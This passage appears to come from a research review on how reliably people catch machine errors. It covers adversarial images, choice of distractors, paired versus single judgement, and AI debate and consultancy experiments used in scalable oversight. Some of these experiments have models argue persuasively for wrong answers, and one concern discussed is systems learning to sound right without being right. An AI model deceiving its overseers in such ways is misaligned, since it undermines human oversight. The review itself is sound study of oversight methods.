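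Experiment 3 compared images made to fool a classifier of photographs with images made to fool a classifier of handwritten digits. Both sets included regular patterns and images resembling television static. The 198 participants included in the analysis chose among ten labels for every image, so the chance level of agreement with the machine was 10%. They agreed with it about 26% of the time on the images for photograph classifiers and close to 10% of the time on the images for digit classifiers. On the static-like digit images, agreement was indistinguishable from chance.

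Dujmović and colleagues interpreted this as a difference between images, but the distractors had changed too. Participants looking at a digit image chose among ten numerals, which have much more in common with one another than a volcano has with a baseball. Colour can't help them choose between a 3 and an 8. Some of the fall from 26% may therefore come from the labels.

Experiment 4 avoids that problem because the label stayed fixed and participants chose among images. The researchers made their own static-like images with a standard method that changes pixels step by step until a classifier is more than 99% confident. On each trial, 200 people saw three of these images and five real photographs of a category, and picked the image they thought contained the object. They performed at chance, and no single image did significantly better. In Zhou and Firestone's similar experiment, people had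 matched all eight static images at above-chance rates. Evidently, two methods of making static-like images can differ greatly in how much recognizable content they leave in the images.

An image that fools only one classifier might reflect a quirk of that classifier, so Experiment 5 used 20 images that at least nine out of ten classifiers labelled the same way. With random distractors, people again scored well above chance (25%). With competitive distractors, they scored slightly but significantly below it. Two steps taken before the experiment made a low score more likely. The first author removed images that really looked like their category, and the researchers chose the competing labels with the help of 20 people's descriptions of what each image looked like to them. Labels that people come up with unprompted are bound to appeal to others, so a score near or below 25% isn't very surprising.

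### Which distractors are fair?

Zhou and Firestone accept that people probably couldn't name most of these images without seeing some labels first. They argue that the comparison is still fair because a classifier, like the participants, picks the best label from a list it has. They add that in real settings people often know the options. For example, a driver who sees odd marks on a speed-limit sign knows that a machine will read the sign as one of a few numbers.

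The first argument justifies giving people a list, but not one whose wrong alternatives are easy to rule out. AlexNet chose "volcano" from a list that also contained "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". Dujmović and colleagues say that the choice of wrong alternatives should make no difference to someone who sees in the image whatever made AlexNet confident.

The speed-limit example may favour the critics. Speed limits are few and look alike, so the driver's task is closer to that of the participants given competitive distractors. Zhou and Firestone's experiment with altered handwritten digits had a similarly short list of nine possible answers. Average agreement was 16%, compared with 11% for guessing.

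The competitive distractors may also have been unfair to the participants. The researchers chose them from 999 wrong labels by their own judgement and expected them to lower the score. Suppose that "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp" were the three labels out of 999 that people would find most fitting for an orange curve. Someone who picked AlexNet's label, "volcano", a quarter of the time would then find it about as fitting as those three. That would be impressive agreement with AlexNet, but it would look like failure when compared with a chance level of 25%. The researchers didn't search for the best three, and the participants' agreement was probably weaker than this, since AlexNet's label ranked only ninth on average when people chose among 48. Still, the more fitting the distractors are, the weaker a score near 25% is as evidence that people disagree with AlexNet.

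Zimmermann and colleagues also had to consider whether making their task harder had made it unfair. For two models, they replaced the most extreme test images with slightly less extreme ones, and scores dropped sharply. The change would have been unfair if a unit responded to one thing at the very top of its range and to another just below, because the example images would then have been no guide to the new test images. They checked the distribution of the units' responses and found a single peak that tapered off smoothly, with no sign of a separate group of images at the top, so they concluded that the harder task still tested the same behaviour.

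A simpler way to check distractors in a test of error detection is to see whether someone who knows the subject can still reject them. A tempting wrong diagnosis, for example, is fair if a specialist can rule it out. This check doesn't work for fooling images because they have no specialists. The orange curve isn't a picture of a volcano, and the only basis for that label is the classifier's output.

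Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, used more modern classifiers than AlexNet and took the distractor from a second classifier. They generated 1,008 images on which two of four classifiers, all trained to resist adversarial attacks, confidently disagreed. For example, one answered "lion" and the other "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two labels. Each classifier matched people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time. The majority answer of the other people who saw an image predicted an individual's choice at least 85% of the time, so the participants weren't guessing.

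That 50% isn't comparable to Zhou and Firestone's 74%, because on every trial the participant sided with one classifier and against another, so the four classifiers had to average 50% whatever people saw. The informative result is that none of them stood out. A classifier that matched human judgement could have scored about 86%, and its rivals correspondingly less, according to simulations by Reznik and colleagues.

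When Reznik and colleagues scored each classifier on images designed to make two other classifiers disagree, agreement rose to between 64.6% and 72.0%. The lower and higher figures come from the same pool of human answers, but differ in whether the researchers had built the image and its two labels to expose errors in the classifier being scored.

*Three Options Are Optimal for Multiple-Choice Items* (Rodriguez, 2005) reviewed 80 years of research on school and professional tests and concluded that three options are usually enough, largely because additional wrong answers tend to be so implausible that hardly anyone picks them. A four-option question with two such answers is in practice a two-option question, so people with only a vague idea of the subject can score 50% on such questions by ruling out the implausible answers and guessing. Compared with the nominal chance level of 25%, that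 score makes weak knowledge look substantial. Researchers can check for this problem by reporting how often participants chose each wrong answer. This check also matters for the reading-comprehension questions used in experiments on AI debate.

### Images and distractors as samples

The usual margin of error on a score reflects only the choice of participants. In Dujmović and colleagues' competitive group, individual scores had a standard deviation of 11.67 points, so with 100 people the average of 28.5% has a margin of error of about 2.3 points. This is how much the average might change if another 100 people took the same test. It doesn't cover how much the average might change with ten other images, or with other distractors for the same ten.

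The uncertainty from the images can easily be larger. If the standard deviation of agreement across images were 20 points, the average over ten images would typically be off by about six points, however many people took part.

Distractors raise the same issue. The random group got new distractors on every trial, so its score averages over many combinations of labels. The competitive group always saw the same three distractors for each image, 30 in all, and another researcher might have picked 30 that were easier or harder. The comparison between the groups is more reliable than either score, because both groups saw the same ten images and their scores differed by 21 points.

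Averages also hide how much agreement varies from image to image. A few images with very high agreement, such as the chain-link fence, pull Zhou and Firestone's mean above the median. Dujmović and colleagues prefer the median for this reason, and found only eight images on which human choices seemed to agree systematically with the machine. The median better describes the typical image, while the mean is what a person would score over the whole set. A chart of agreement for each image is more useful than either because it shows the variation.

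Reznik and colleagues show how to account for the choice of images in the margin of error. They drew a new set of participants at random from the original ones, allowing repeats, and did the same with the images. They then recalculated the scores, repeated this 10,000 times and reported the range that contained the middle 95% of the results. For one classifier the range was 47.3% to 55.3%, or four points either side of the average. If they had treated the roughly 5,000 relevant answers as independent, the margin would have been about 1.4 points.

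All of the labels came from eight categories, among them lions, race cars and container ships, and even this reshuffling never replaced a category with a new one. The margin therefore applies to other images and other people but not to other sets of labels.

With a limited budget, adding items is usually better than collecting more answers per item. Colin and colleagues reasoned that more answers make the scores for the chosen items more precise, while more items make the set more representative. They tested more than 500 features in each model, compared with about 80 in earlier work. An equivalent error-detection experiment would show each participant a different selection from a large pool of outputs and redraw the distractors each time from a pool chosen in advance.

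## Is it easier to compare several outputs than to judge one?

People usually find it easier to pick out a wrong output when a right one is beside it. In the cleanest test, on synthetic speech, listeners who judged one clip at a time were right about 70% of the time, while those who heard a fake and a genuine clip together picked out the fake 86% of the time. Part of that gain comes from the format itself and would appear even if listeners were no better at telling the clips apart. People at work also usually have only one output to look at.

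### What the second output adds

A paired test removes the effect of a general readiness to accept, because that readiness applies equally to both outputs and the checker has to pick one as wrong. For example, a checker with a d′ of 1 and a criterion of 0.5, which is a fairly strong lean towards accepting, catches only 50% of the wrong outputs and flags 16% of the right ones when judging them singly. Given one right and one wrong output and asked which is wrong, the same person will answer correctly 76% of the time.

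Even a checker with no bias toward either answer does better on pairs, because two outputs provide more evidence than one. The forced-choice formula includes that gain, but it does not include the benefit of using the second output as a reference. For example, a translated sentence may read strangely because the original is strange. A checker who sees two translations can notice that both are strange and concentrate on where they differ. If people use the second output this way, they should score higher on pairs than their d′ on single outputs predicts.

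Mai, Bray and colleagues (2023), in *Warning*, randomly assigned 529 people to judge speech clips either one at a time or in pairs. The genuine clips were recordings of one English speaker and one Mandarin speaker, and the synthetic clips were the same sentences generated by a speech model trained on those voices. One group heard 20 single clips and said whether each was real. The other heard 20 pairs, each with a genuine and a synthetic version of one sentence, and said which was fake.

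Listeners who heard single clips caught 73% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 32% of the genuine clips, for a d′ of 1.07. That predicts a score of about 78% on pairs, but listeners who heard pairs scored 85.6%, which implies a d′ of 1.50. (These conversions, like the others in this section, are new calculations from the published figures.) Pairs would give about this eight-point advantage if half of the variation in how fake a clip sounds came from things both clips share, such as the wording. Some of the difference may also arise because the d′ of 1.07 comes from pooled answers, which probably makes it a little too low.

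Groh, Epstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deepfake Detection by Human Crowds, Machines, and Machine-informed Crowds*, asked visitors to a website to spot deepfakes, mostly videos in which a neural network had swapped or altered a face. In one experiment, 5,524 people saw deepfakes beside the original videos. Of those who saw at least ten pairs, 82% did better than the winning program from a public deepfake-detection contest. In another experiment, 9,492 people judged single videos, and only 13% to 37% did better than the program, depending on the group.

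These figures make pairs look far easier to judge, but the two experiments used different videos, and the program's score to beat was 65% in the paired experiment and 80% in the other. Paid participants got 66% of the single videos right, which would have just beaten the program's score in the paired experiment.

The single-video experiment better shows how readily people accept videos as real. The paid participants recognised 75% of the real videos but only 57% of the deepfakes, so they leaned towards answering "real". They answered "deepfake" more often as they went on. By the last of their 20 videos, they were about 18% better at catching deepfakes and 18% worse at recognising real videos, with no detectable change in overall accuracy. This drift can't affect a paired test, where everyone flags exactly one of two videos. *Is this real?*, which compared people with detection programs on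 newer fakes, found that people performed at chance on deepfake face images and still tended to call them real.

A deepfake is a fabrication rather than a machine's mistake. The listeners and viewers looked for unnatural pauses or flickering faces, but a false statement in a chatbot's answer may have no such signs.

### One heatmap or four

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested whether visual explanations help people tell when an image classifier is wrong, using mistakes that classifiers had really made. It reported 19 studies with 50 participants each, 950 in all. One of the explanations was GradCAM, a heatmap of the parts of a picture that contributed to the classifier's answer. In the main studies, the classifier identified which of 200 bird species a photo showed.

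In the single-output task, participants saw a photo with the heatmap for the classifier's answer and rated how confident they were in that answer. With GradCAM, they accepted 72.4% of the right answers and 67.2% of the wrong ones. The hit rate is therefore 32.8% and the false-alarm rate 27.6%, which gives

d′ = z(0.328) − z(0.276) = −0.45 + 0.59 ≈ 0.15

and a criterion of 0.52. These participants could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones and leaned strongly towards accepting. Each rate has a margin of error of six or seven points, so the true d′ may well be zero.

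Kim and colleagues tested three other explanation methods. BagNet produces a heatmap by adding up evidence from small regions of the picture. ProtoPNet matches regions to patches of photos it was trained on, and ProtoTree arranges such patches in a decision tree. They also tried two of the methods on ImageNet photos.

| Explanation | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
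| GradCAM, birds | 72.4% | 67.2% | 0.15 | 0.52 |
| BagNet, birds | 75.6% | 57.6% | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| ProtoPNet, birds | 73.2% | 53.6% | 0.53 | 0.35 |
| ProtoTree, birds | 66.0% | 62.8% | 0.09 | 0.37 |
| GradCAM, ImageNet | 70.8% | 55.2% | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| BagNet, ImageNet | 66.0% | 64.4% | 0.04 | 0.39 |

Participants leaned towards accepting in every row. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the explanations, which they think make people believe the classifier even when it is wrong. But the study had no comparison group without explanations, so participants may simply have been inclined to accept whatever they were shown.

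In the four-way task, participants saw four heatmaps for the same photo, each for a different species, and picked the one for the correct species. The correct species was always one of the four, because when the classifier was wrong, the researchers combined its top three answers with the true one. With GradCAM heatmaps, participants picked the correct species 71.2% of the time when the classifier was right and 26.4% when it was wrong, compared with 25% for guessing.

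A score of 71.2% with four alternatives implies a d′ of about 1.5, ten times the figure from the single-output task, but this does not show that comparison made people ten times better at catching errors. Someone who always picked the classifier's choice would score 100% on the photos it classified correctly and 0% on the others, without ever detecting an error. Participants probably did something like this some of the time. When Kim and colleagues asked which species the classifier had chosen, people identified it 69.2% of the time when it was right and 53.6% of the time when it was wrong. The four heatmaps helped people identify the classifier's choice but gave them almost no help in recognising when that choice was wrong.

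The four-way scores also cannot be converted into a detection rate. If participants had flagged an error whenever their own pick differed from the classifier's answer, they would have raised a false alarm on 28.8% of its correct answers. Their hit rate could have been anywhere from 26.4% to 100%, depending on how often they chose the classifier's wrong answer rather than one of the other two wrong answers.

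The explanations also rank differently in the two tasks. In the four-way task, GradCAM scored highest of the four on birds when the classifier was right (the others scored between 33.8% and 54.5%), but in the single-output task it ranked third of four by d′.

When the classifier was wrong, people did no better than guessing, even though they could see the heatmap for the true species next to the one for the classifier's mistake. The alternatives were hard to reject because they included the classifier's top three predictions, and Dujmović and colleagues had already found that tempting distractors can push scores close to chance. A second output helps as a reference only if people can see a difference that is related to the error.

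### Hidden labels and other objections

Kim and colleagues hid the species names so that participants would have to use the heatmaps. Anyone who saw "cardinal" next to a blue bird could reject the answer without looking at the explanation. The researchers chose birds partly for the same reason, since few people can tell 200 species apart.

Hiding the names makes sense in a test of explanations, but a real user would check the name first. The d′ of 0.15 therefore shows how well people can detect errors from a heatmap alone. A birdwatcher who could see the classifier's answer might do far better. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up is far from real use and that an ideal study would involve bird experts. In another version, with ImageNet photos, they told participants what the photo really showed, and scores went down slightly. Kim and colleagues suspect that people then chose the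 heatmap that covered the object most neatly, which is a poor guide to whether it belongs to the right answer.

Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, criticise the design more sharply. They object that people use fine-grained rating scales inconsistently when nobody has agreed what each point means. They also say that the study misrepresented how ProtoPNet and similar methods work, because it sorted the patches by class and hid how strongly each one had matched. Finally, they object that the study tested only two such methods, on a single dataset, and marked the matching patches with rectangles that can be much larger than the region the model used.

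Most of these criticisms concern ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, not the GradCAM figures. The problem with ratings does apply to GradCAM, and it may partly explain why individual participants' scores varied so much. In their own first experiment, Davoodi and colleagues avoided ratings by showing participants two patches and asking which was better. That question is easier to answer consistently, but participants always pick one patch, even if both are useless.

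### Which omelette is more like a cat?

Forcing people to compare images can reveal influences on their judgement that they don't notice. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) made two altered copies of each of a set of ordinary photos, such as one of an omelette. They altered one copy so that classifiers would call it a cat, for example, and the other so that classifiers would call it a truck. At the weakest setting, no pixel value changed by more than two levels on a scale from 0 to 255. Participants could look at both copies for as long as they liked and had to say which was more cat-like.

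At that setting, 389 people chose the copy altered towards the category in question 52% of the time, compared with 85.3% for a neural network not used to make the alterations. The human rate implies a d′ of only 0.07, but the sample was large enough to show that the rate was reliably above 50%. The effect grew with stronger alterations. People's choices between the same two copies also shifted when they had to pick the more truck-like one, so they weren't just choosing the sharper picture. *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* (Elsayed and Mozer, 2024) reports that participants typically felt they were choosing arbitrarily.

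The format is this sensitive because both copies show the same omelette. Anything that makes the picture look like an omelette is equally present in both, so only the alterations can affect the choice. Mai and colleagues' listeners had the same advantage when they heard one sentence in two versions.

These results don't show that people noticed a fault. Both copies had been altered, so there was no clean image to find, and nobody asked participants whether anything was wrong. Someone who feels that a choice is arbitrary also has no reason to object. A checker with a d′ of only 0.07 who flagged 5% of untouched images would flag about 6% of altered ones.

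When Veerabadran and colleagues showed people altered images one at a time and asked what they were, people made relatively few errors, even with alterations eight times as strong. Someone who scored barely above chance in the paired test would presumably still have immediately rejected the machine's mistaken label of "cat" for an omelette.

### Translations and chatbot answers side by side

The closest recent test with machine-written text comes from translation. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) had professional translators mark errors in machine translations, viewing either one translation at a time or two translations of the same text side by side. The study used 377 passages translated from Chinese to English and 104 from English to German. The same three translators marked a given translation in both formats.

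Translators marked errors more consistently when they saw two translations side by side. When they worked on one translation at a time, they marked only 27% of the errors shared by both translations the same way in the Chinese material, and 45% in the German. With the translations side by side, these figures rose to 68% and 79%. Translators also agreed with one another somewhat more, and in the Chinese material they marked more errors of meaning.

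The low figures for single translations are a reason for caution about single-output judgement, since professionals overlooked in one text errors they had marked in another. The improvement with side-by-side comparison is harder to interpret, because a translator who marks an error in one translation can look across and mark the same error in the other. This raises consistency even if the translator is no better at spotting errors. There was also no answer key, so some of the additional marks could be false alarms.

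Consistency improved by about 20 points even for translations that had not been shown together. Song and colleagues suggest that working with pairs sharpened the translators' standards. Each of these translations had appeared beside another one, however, so the result does not show whether the benefit would carry over to people who later judge single outputs.

In one dataset from *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), researchers took pairs of long chatbot answers and planted one to three wrong names, numbers or dates in one answer of each pair. Three people then said which answer was better. They called 18% of the pairs a tie and preferred the answer without planted errors in 77% of the rest. If ties count as misses, they identified the better answer in 63% of all pairs. If they had been forced to choose and had guessed on the ties, the score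 would have been about 72%.

Ties were more common in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), where eight people compared answers from two versions of an assistant. They called 39 of 96 pairs equally good. A forced choice would have turned those ties into apparent preferences. In the other 57 pairs, their preference matched an automatic correctness score 41 times, but a language model produced that score, so it is a weaker standard than a planted error.

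These figures can't show how much the pairing helped, because no participants checked the same answers one at a time. Measuring that would require an experiment that randomly assigns people to judge chatbot answers either in pairs or one at a time, as Mai and colleagues did with speech.

### With only one output to check

Mai and colleagues call their own paired set-up "unrealistic". A bank clerk who gets a suspicious call may know the customer's voice but won't have a genuine recording of the customer saying the same sentence. Most people who use AI at work also have no correct answer to compare with the machine's, because if they had one they wouldn't need to use the machine.

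Participants in a paired test also know that exactly one of the two outputs is wrong, as do judges in experiments where they choose between two answers, each with an argument for it. People at work don't know this, and knowing that there is an error to find may help them find it. *Diverse Misinformation* (2022) reports that people who had not been told to look for deepfakes identified videos correctly 51% of the time, while Groh and colleagues' paid participants, who had been told, were correct 66% of the time. The two studies differed in other ways too, so the gap only suggests that being told helps.

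Chatbot users can compare outputs themselves by asking a second model the same question. If the two answers contradict each other, at least one is wrong, and the user knows what to check. But if both models make the same mistake, comparing their answers won't reveal it, and the agreement may even reassure the user.

The reference can also come from the source material. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), participants checked single AI answers, some with known errors, using either the full document, passages retrieved from it, or a language model's explanation of whether the document supported the answer. People with the passages judged about as well as people with the full document and worked faster. People with the explanations were also quick, but they relied on them too much and were less accurate, and long answers seemed to make this worse.

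## What do two-answer tests of AI debate show about catching errors?

People pick the right answer more often after hearing two advisers argue for opposite answers than after hearing one adviser who may be lying. In the two best-known experiments, they were right 84% of the time with two advisers and 74% with one, and 88% and 78% respectively. Signal detection theory predicts a gap of about that size when a judge hears a case for both answers instead of one. The gap also depends on how often the single adviser is wrong, which the experimenters set at half the time.

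### A story that only the advisers can read

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to train AI. Two equally capable systems would argue over a question in front of a less knowledgeable human judge. They expected this to reward honesty as long as lying is harder than refuting a lie. To test the idea, experimenters need questions that have known answers but that judges can't answer alone.

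Many two-answer tests of AI debate use multiple-choice questions from *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021) about long passages, mostly science-fiction stories. Human accuracy on these questions was 93.5%, but people working under tight time limits could answer only half of them. Each question has four options, and the debate experiments keep the correct answer and one wrong answer. For example, one question asks about the main concern of an alien ship. The correct answer is delivering its passengers unharmed to its masters, and the wrong answer is delivering them unharmed to the bounty hunters who are after them. A judge who hasn't read the story can't know that it never mentions bounty hunters.

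In a debate, each answer has its own defender. Debate is usually compared with what *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) calls consultancy, in which the judge questions a single consultant. The experimenters assign the consultant to defend the wrong answer half of the time. The judge still sees both answers and has to choose one.

Because these tests offer two answers, the chance level is 50%, and the difficulty depends largely on the distractor. The base rate of errors is also 50%, because consultants are wrong in half of the sessions and exactly one of the two debaters is wrong in every debate.

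### From no benefit to ten points

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, had 14 experienced writers argue for one answer or the other in up to 500 characters, with one to three quotes from the story. Then 194 online workers chose between the two answers, with 90 seconds to look at the story. On some questions they saw only the story, on others also the quotes for both answers, and on others the arguments as well. On questions whose wrong answers met both of the researchers' selection rules, workers were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% with the quotes, and 71.7% with both quotes and arguments, so the quotes helped but adding the arguments did not.

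Those arguments were written independently, so neither could point out the other's weaknesses. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) therefore added a counter-argument to each in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*. They kept the better half of 32 judges, allowed five minutes per judgement and let judges abstain. Judges were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7% when they read everything. With the story and quotes but no arguments, judges were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.5%. The difference was not statistically significant.

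Michael and colleagues used live debates. Their 19 participants, most of them student debaters, served as both advisers and judges. Judges could not open the story and saw only short quotes from it, which the software marked as genuine. They could question the advisers and chose when to stop, but each extra round slightly lowered their score. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. With GPT-4 as the adviser, they were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies, and the researchers detected no difference between the two formats.

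Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, did find that debate helped when the advisers were language models. They had GPT-4-Turbo write 16 versions of each argument and used the one it rated most persuasive. The human judges were right 88% of the time after debates and 78% after consultancies. People who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time.

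| Study | Judges | What they could read | Compared with | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one turn | 194 online workers | Story for 90 seconds, quotes, arguments | The same without arguments | 71.7% v 73.3% |
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | 16 selected freelancers | Story for up to five minutes, quotes, arguments, rebuttals | Story and quotes only | 72.2% v 74.8% |
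| Michael and colleagues, human advisers | 19 people, mostly student debaters | Quotes and arguments | One adviser | 84% v 74% |
| Khan and colleagues | 21 trained annotators | Quotes and arguments | One adviser | 88% v 78% |

### Why the findings differ

The differences in the table's fourth column probably explain most of the disagreement, and both sets of results can be true. The 2022 studies tested whether arguments help people who already have the story and the relevant quotes. The later studies tested whether two advisers are better than one who lies half the time, when the judge has no other source.

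The scores fit this reading. If each abstention in the two-turn study counts as a coin flip, judges with the story and quotes but no arguments would have scored about 79%, close to what judges in the later studies scored after questioning a single adviser. The comparison is rough because the questions and judges differed. Neither later study had a group that saw the quotes without any arguments, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from the debaters' reasoning and how much from the evidence they found.

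Interaction is a weaker explanation. Khan and colleagues found identical accuracy whether judges could ask questions or only read a finished transcript. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024), which used language models as judges, found that changing the number of turns had little effect. Time pressure doesn't explain much either, since Parrish and colleagues found virtually the same performance with limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds.

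The later studies probably used harder distractors than the one-turn study, so easier distractors can't explain their better results. In the one-turn study, a wrong option qualified if at least three of five hurried readers had chosen it, or if more than half of the careful readers, who had read the whole story, called it the best distractor. Michael and colleagues and Khan and colleagues used the careful readers' choice, and included only questions that every careful reader had answered correctly and most hurried readers had got wrong. When Parrish and colleagues split their results by who had picked the distractor, workers who had only the story scored 70.2% when only the hurried readers had picked it and 62.5% when only the careful readers had.

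The judges' skill and motivation may have mattered more. Michael and colleagues ranked their judges on a leaderboard and told them the right answer after each session, while Khan and colleagues trained 30 people and kept 21. The timing of Michael and colleagues' study is also a weakness, because they began collecting debates in February 2023 but developed the consultancy condition only in June, and the participants changed over those months.

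### Debates without a hidden text

More recent experiments test people on real-world claims instead of a secret story. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, to judge whether claims about the disease were true or false. This format needs no distractor, though the researchers still chose the claims. GPT-4o argued for both sides (debate) or for only one (consultancy). Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after consultancies.

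The consultancy results also show how much a person's first opinion matters. When the adviser was wrong, 49% of judges who had initially been right ended with the right answer, compared with only 19% of those who had initially made the same mistake as the adviser.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested 507 people in five conditions. The topics were ten scientific and technological developments that the researchers thought few people would know well. Claude Opus 4.5 argued for a true statement, a false one or, in debates, both. The false statement in each pair followed from a broader false belief, such as that supersonic airliners never existed. Accuracy rose from 41.3% before a debate to 57.6% after it, but went from 51.3% to 48.8% with a consultancy, in which Claude argued for only one statement.

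The rise after debates was statistically significant, but the debate group had started below chance. If its members had dropped their first opinions and guessed, their score would have risen to 50%, which accounts for about half of the gain. The published percentages fit groups of 92 and 80 people, so the debate group's final score of 57.6% has a margin of error of about ten points and isn't reliably above either 50% or the consultancy group's score. A larger sample, which includes people who read a debate before discussing it with others, provides better evidence. People in that sample were right 61.3% of the time.

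These gains are much smaller than the 28-point gap between Khan and colleagues' debate judges and people who had no help. This may be partly because a genuine quote from a story can settle a question about it. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without verified quotes, a dishonest debater could invent a different plot. Kenton and colleagues found a similar pattern with model judges. Debate beat answering alone on tasks with a hidden text but gave little or no advantage on other tasks.

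### What the second adviser adds

Consultancy can be scored as a single-output judgement, because the judge either follows the adviser or doesn't. Rejecting a wrong adviser is then a hit and rejecting a right one is a false alarm. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, human consultants who defended the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time, which makes the hit rate 60%. If half of the consultants were right, the overall score of 74% implies a false-alarm rate of about 12%. So

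d′ = z(0.60) − z(0.12) = 0.25 + 1.18 = 1.43

The criterion is 0.46, a lean towards accepting. Under the formula for two alternatives, someone with a d′ of 1.43 who hears a case for each answer should choose correctly Φ(1.43/√2), or 84%, of the time. The debate judges also scored 84%. The table repeats this new calculation for the other experiments that report results for right and wrong advisers separately.

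| Advisers | Wrong adviser rejected | Right adviser rejected | d′ | Predicted debate score | Actual debate score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans (Michael and colleagues) | 60% | 12% | 1.43 | 84% | 84% |
| GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | 87% | 26% | 1.77 | 89% | 78% |
| GPT-4o (Rahman and colleagues) | 37% | 16% | 0.67 | 68% | 70% |

In two of the three cases, debate did about as well as the formula predicts for adding any second piece of evidence, even if rebuttal contributes nothing. Khan and colleagues' 78% for consultancy would similarly predict at least 86% for debate, and the actual figure was 88%. Rebuttal may still have helped. Michael and colleagues and Khan and colleagues gave each debater half as much space as a consultant, so the opposition between debaters may have made up for the shorter arguments. The samples are also small, so the predictions could be off by several points.

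GPT-4 is the exception. When it lied as a consultant, judges caught it 87% of the time, which left debate little room to help. As a debater, it responded poorly to its opponent's arguments, and 35% of the material it quoted had already appeared.

A more direct way to isolate the effect of rebuttal is double consultancy, in which the judge reads two one-sided cases that don't respond to each other. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) compared this with debate, using model judges. With one turn each, the two formats look the same to the judge, and before full training the judges were equally accurate with both. After training to win debates, models wrote arguments that helped judges more, even though they never answered their opponent, so the benefit in that case came from what the models had learned to write.

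Debate looks better when measured by hit rates than by overall scores. Suppose one of the two debaters is the machine whose answer needs checking. A judge who picks the right side 84% of the time rejects 84% of that machine's wrong answers and 16% of its right ones. With a single human adviser, judges rejected 60% of wrong answers and 12% of right ones. Debate would catch 24 more errors per 100 wrong answers and raise four more false alarms per 100 right ones. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, debate would catch 33 more errors but raise 14 more false alarms for the same numbers of answers.

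### When the adviser chooses its side

In ordinary consultancy, the consultant is assigned the wrong answer half of the time, so a judge who always follows it scores 50%. Kenton and colleagues concede that this probably makes ordinary consultancy easy to beat. They also tested open consultancy, in which the consultant picks the answer it defends, so a judge who always follows it is right as often as the consultant is. In their open debate, one debater picks its side and the other must oppose it.

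Suppose that Michael and colleagues' human consultants had been right 90% of the time, and that judges had still accepted 88% of right answers and rejected 60% of wrong ones. Judges' accuracy in consultancy would have been 0.9 × 88% + 0.1 × 60%, or about 85%. Their accuracy in debate would still have been 84%, because every debate has one right side and one wrong side. Debate's ten-point advantage would have disappeared, although judges would still have caught more of the errors in debate. A judge who always trusted the consultant would have been right 90% of the time. The acceptance and rejection rates might well change, since an honest mistake may be more or less convincing than a lie told on instruction.

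In Kenton and colleagues' study, open consultants convinced the model judges equally well whether the consultants were right or wrong, so the judges' d′ was about zero. In open debate, judges did slightly worse than in open consultancy when the debater had chosen the right answer and much better when it had chosen the wrong one. The researchers picked each wrong answer at random from the incorrect options, so many were probably easier to reject than the wrong answers in the human studies.

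Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) ran the closest human experiment, reported in *Confirmation bias*. They gave 192 people difficult questions on which GPT-4 was right 75% of the time and told them that the model was usually, but not always, right. Half the participants read its arguments for both answers before chatting with it. Reading both arguments did not improve overall accuracy, but it did help when the model's own answer was wrong. Since the model was wrong on a quarter of the questions, a 12-point improvement on those would have raised overall accuracy by only three points.

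An assistant that gives its own answer can also make people look better at checking than they are. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) found that people who chatted with an unreliable assistant did better than either the assistant or people working alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the factual questions and found that people were less likely to be right if they had continued the conversation beyond one turn. They suspect that many participants answered when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model. That strategy can do better than the person or the model alone even if no one notices an error in what the model wrote.

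More recent work with model judges also avoids making a model argue for an answer it was told to defend even if wrong. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), judges assess a stronger model's answers with the help of a critic. The comparison consultancy has no critic but is "not weakened by forced false advocacy".

### What the judge knows in advance

One argument for two-answer tests is that researchers know the correct answer and the judge starts with almost no information. In Michael and colleagues' debates, judges initially gave each answer a probability between 45% and 55% in 91% of cases, so nearly all of their later accuracy came from the advisers. An even split between right and wrong advisers also lets researchers measure performance on both with equal precision. Michael and colleagues intended consultancy to represent the worst case of training on human ratings,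 in which a system may learn to sound right without being right. An adviser that argues hard for a false answer is a sensible way to test that case.

Checking a model's answer at work is more like consultancy than debate, because the person is often deciding whether to accept one model's answer (*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, 2026). But even a judge in a consultancy knows that one of two answers is right, as participants in other paired tests do. In the question about the alien ship, the options differ over who will receive the passengers, so the judge knows where to look for the error before anyone has argued. A user who saw only the answer about bounty hunters would have to think of questioning that detail.

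Michael and colleagues point out that their judges were working out which answer the question's author had marked as correct. Outside the experiment, the right answer to a user's question may depend on why they are asking, and both debaters could be defending poor answers.

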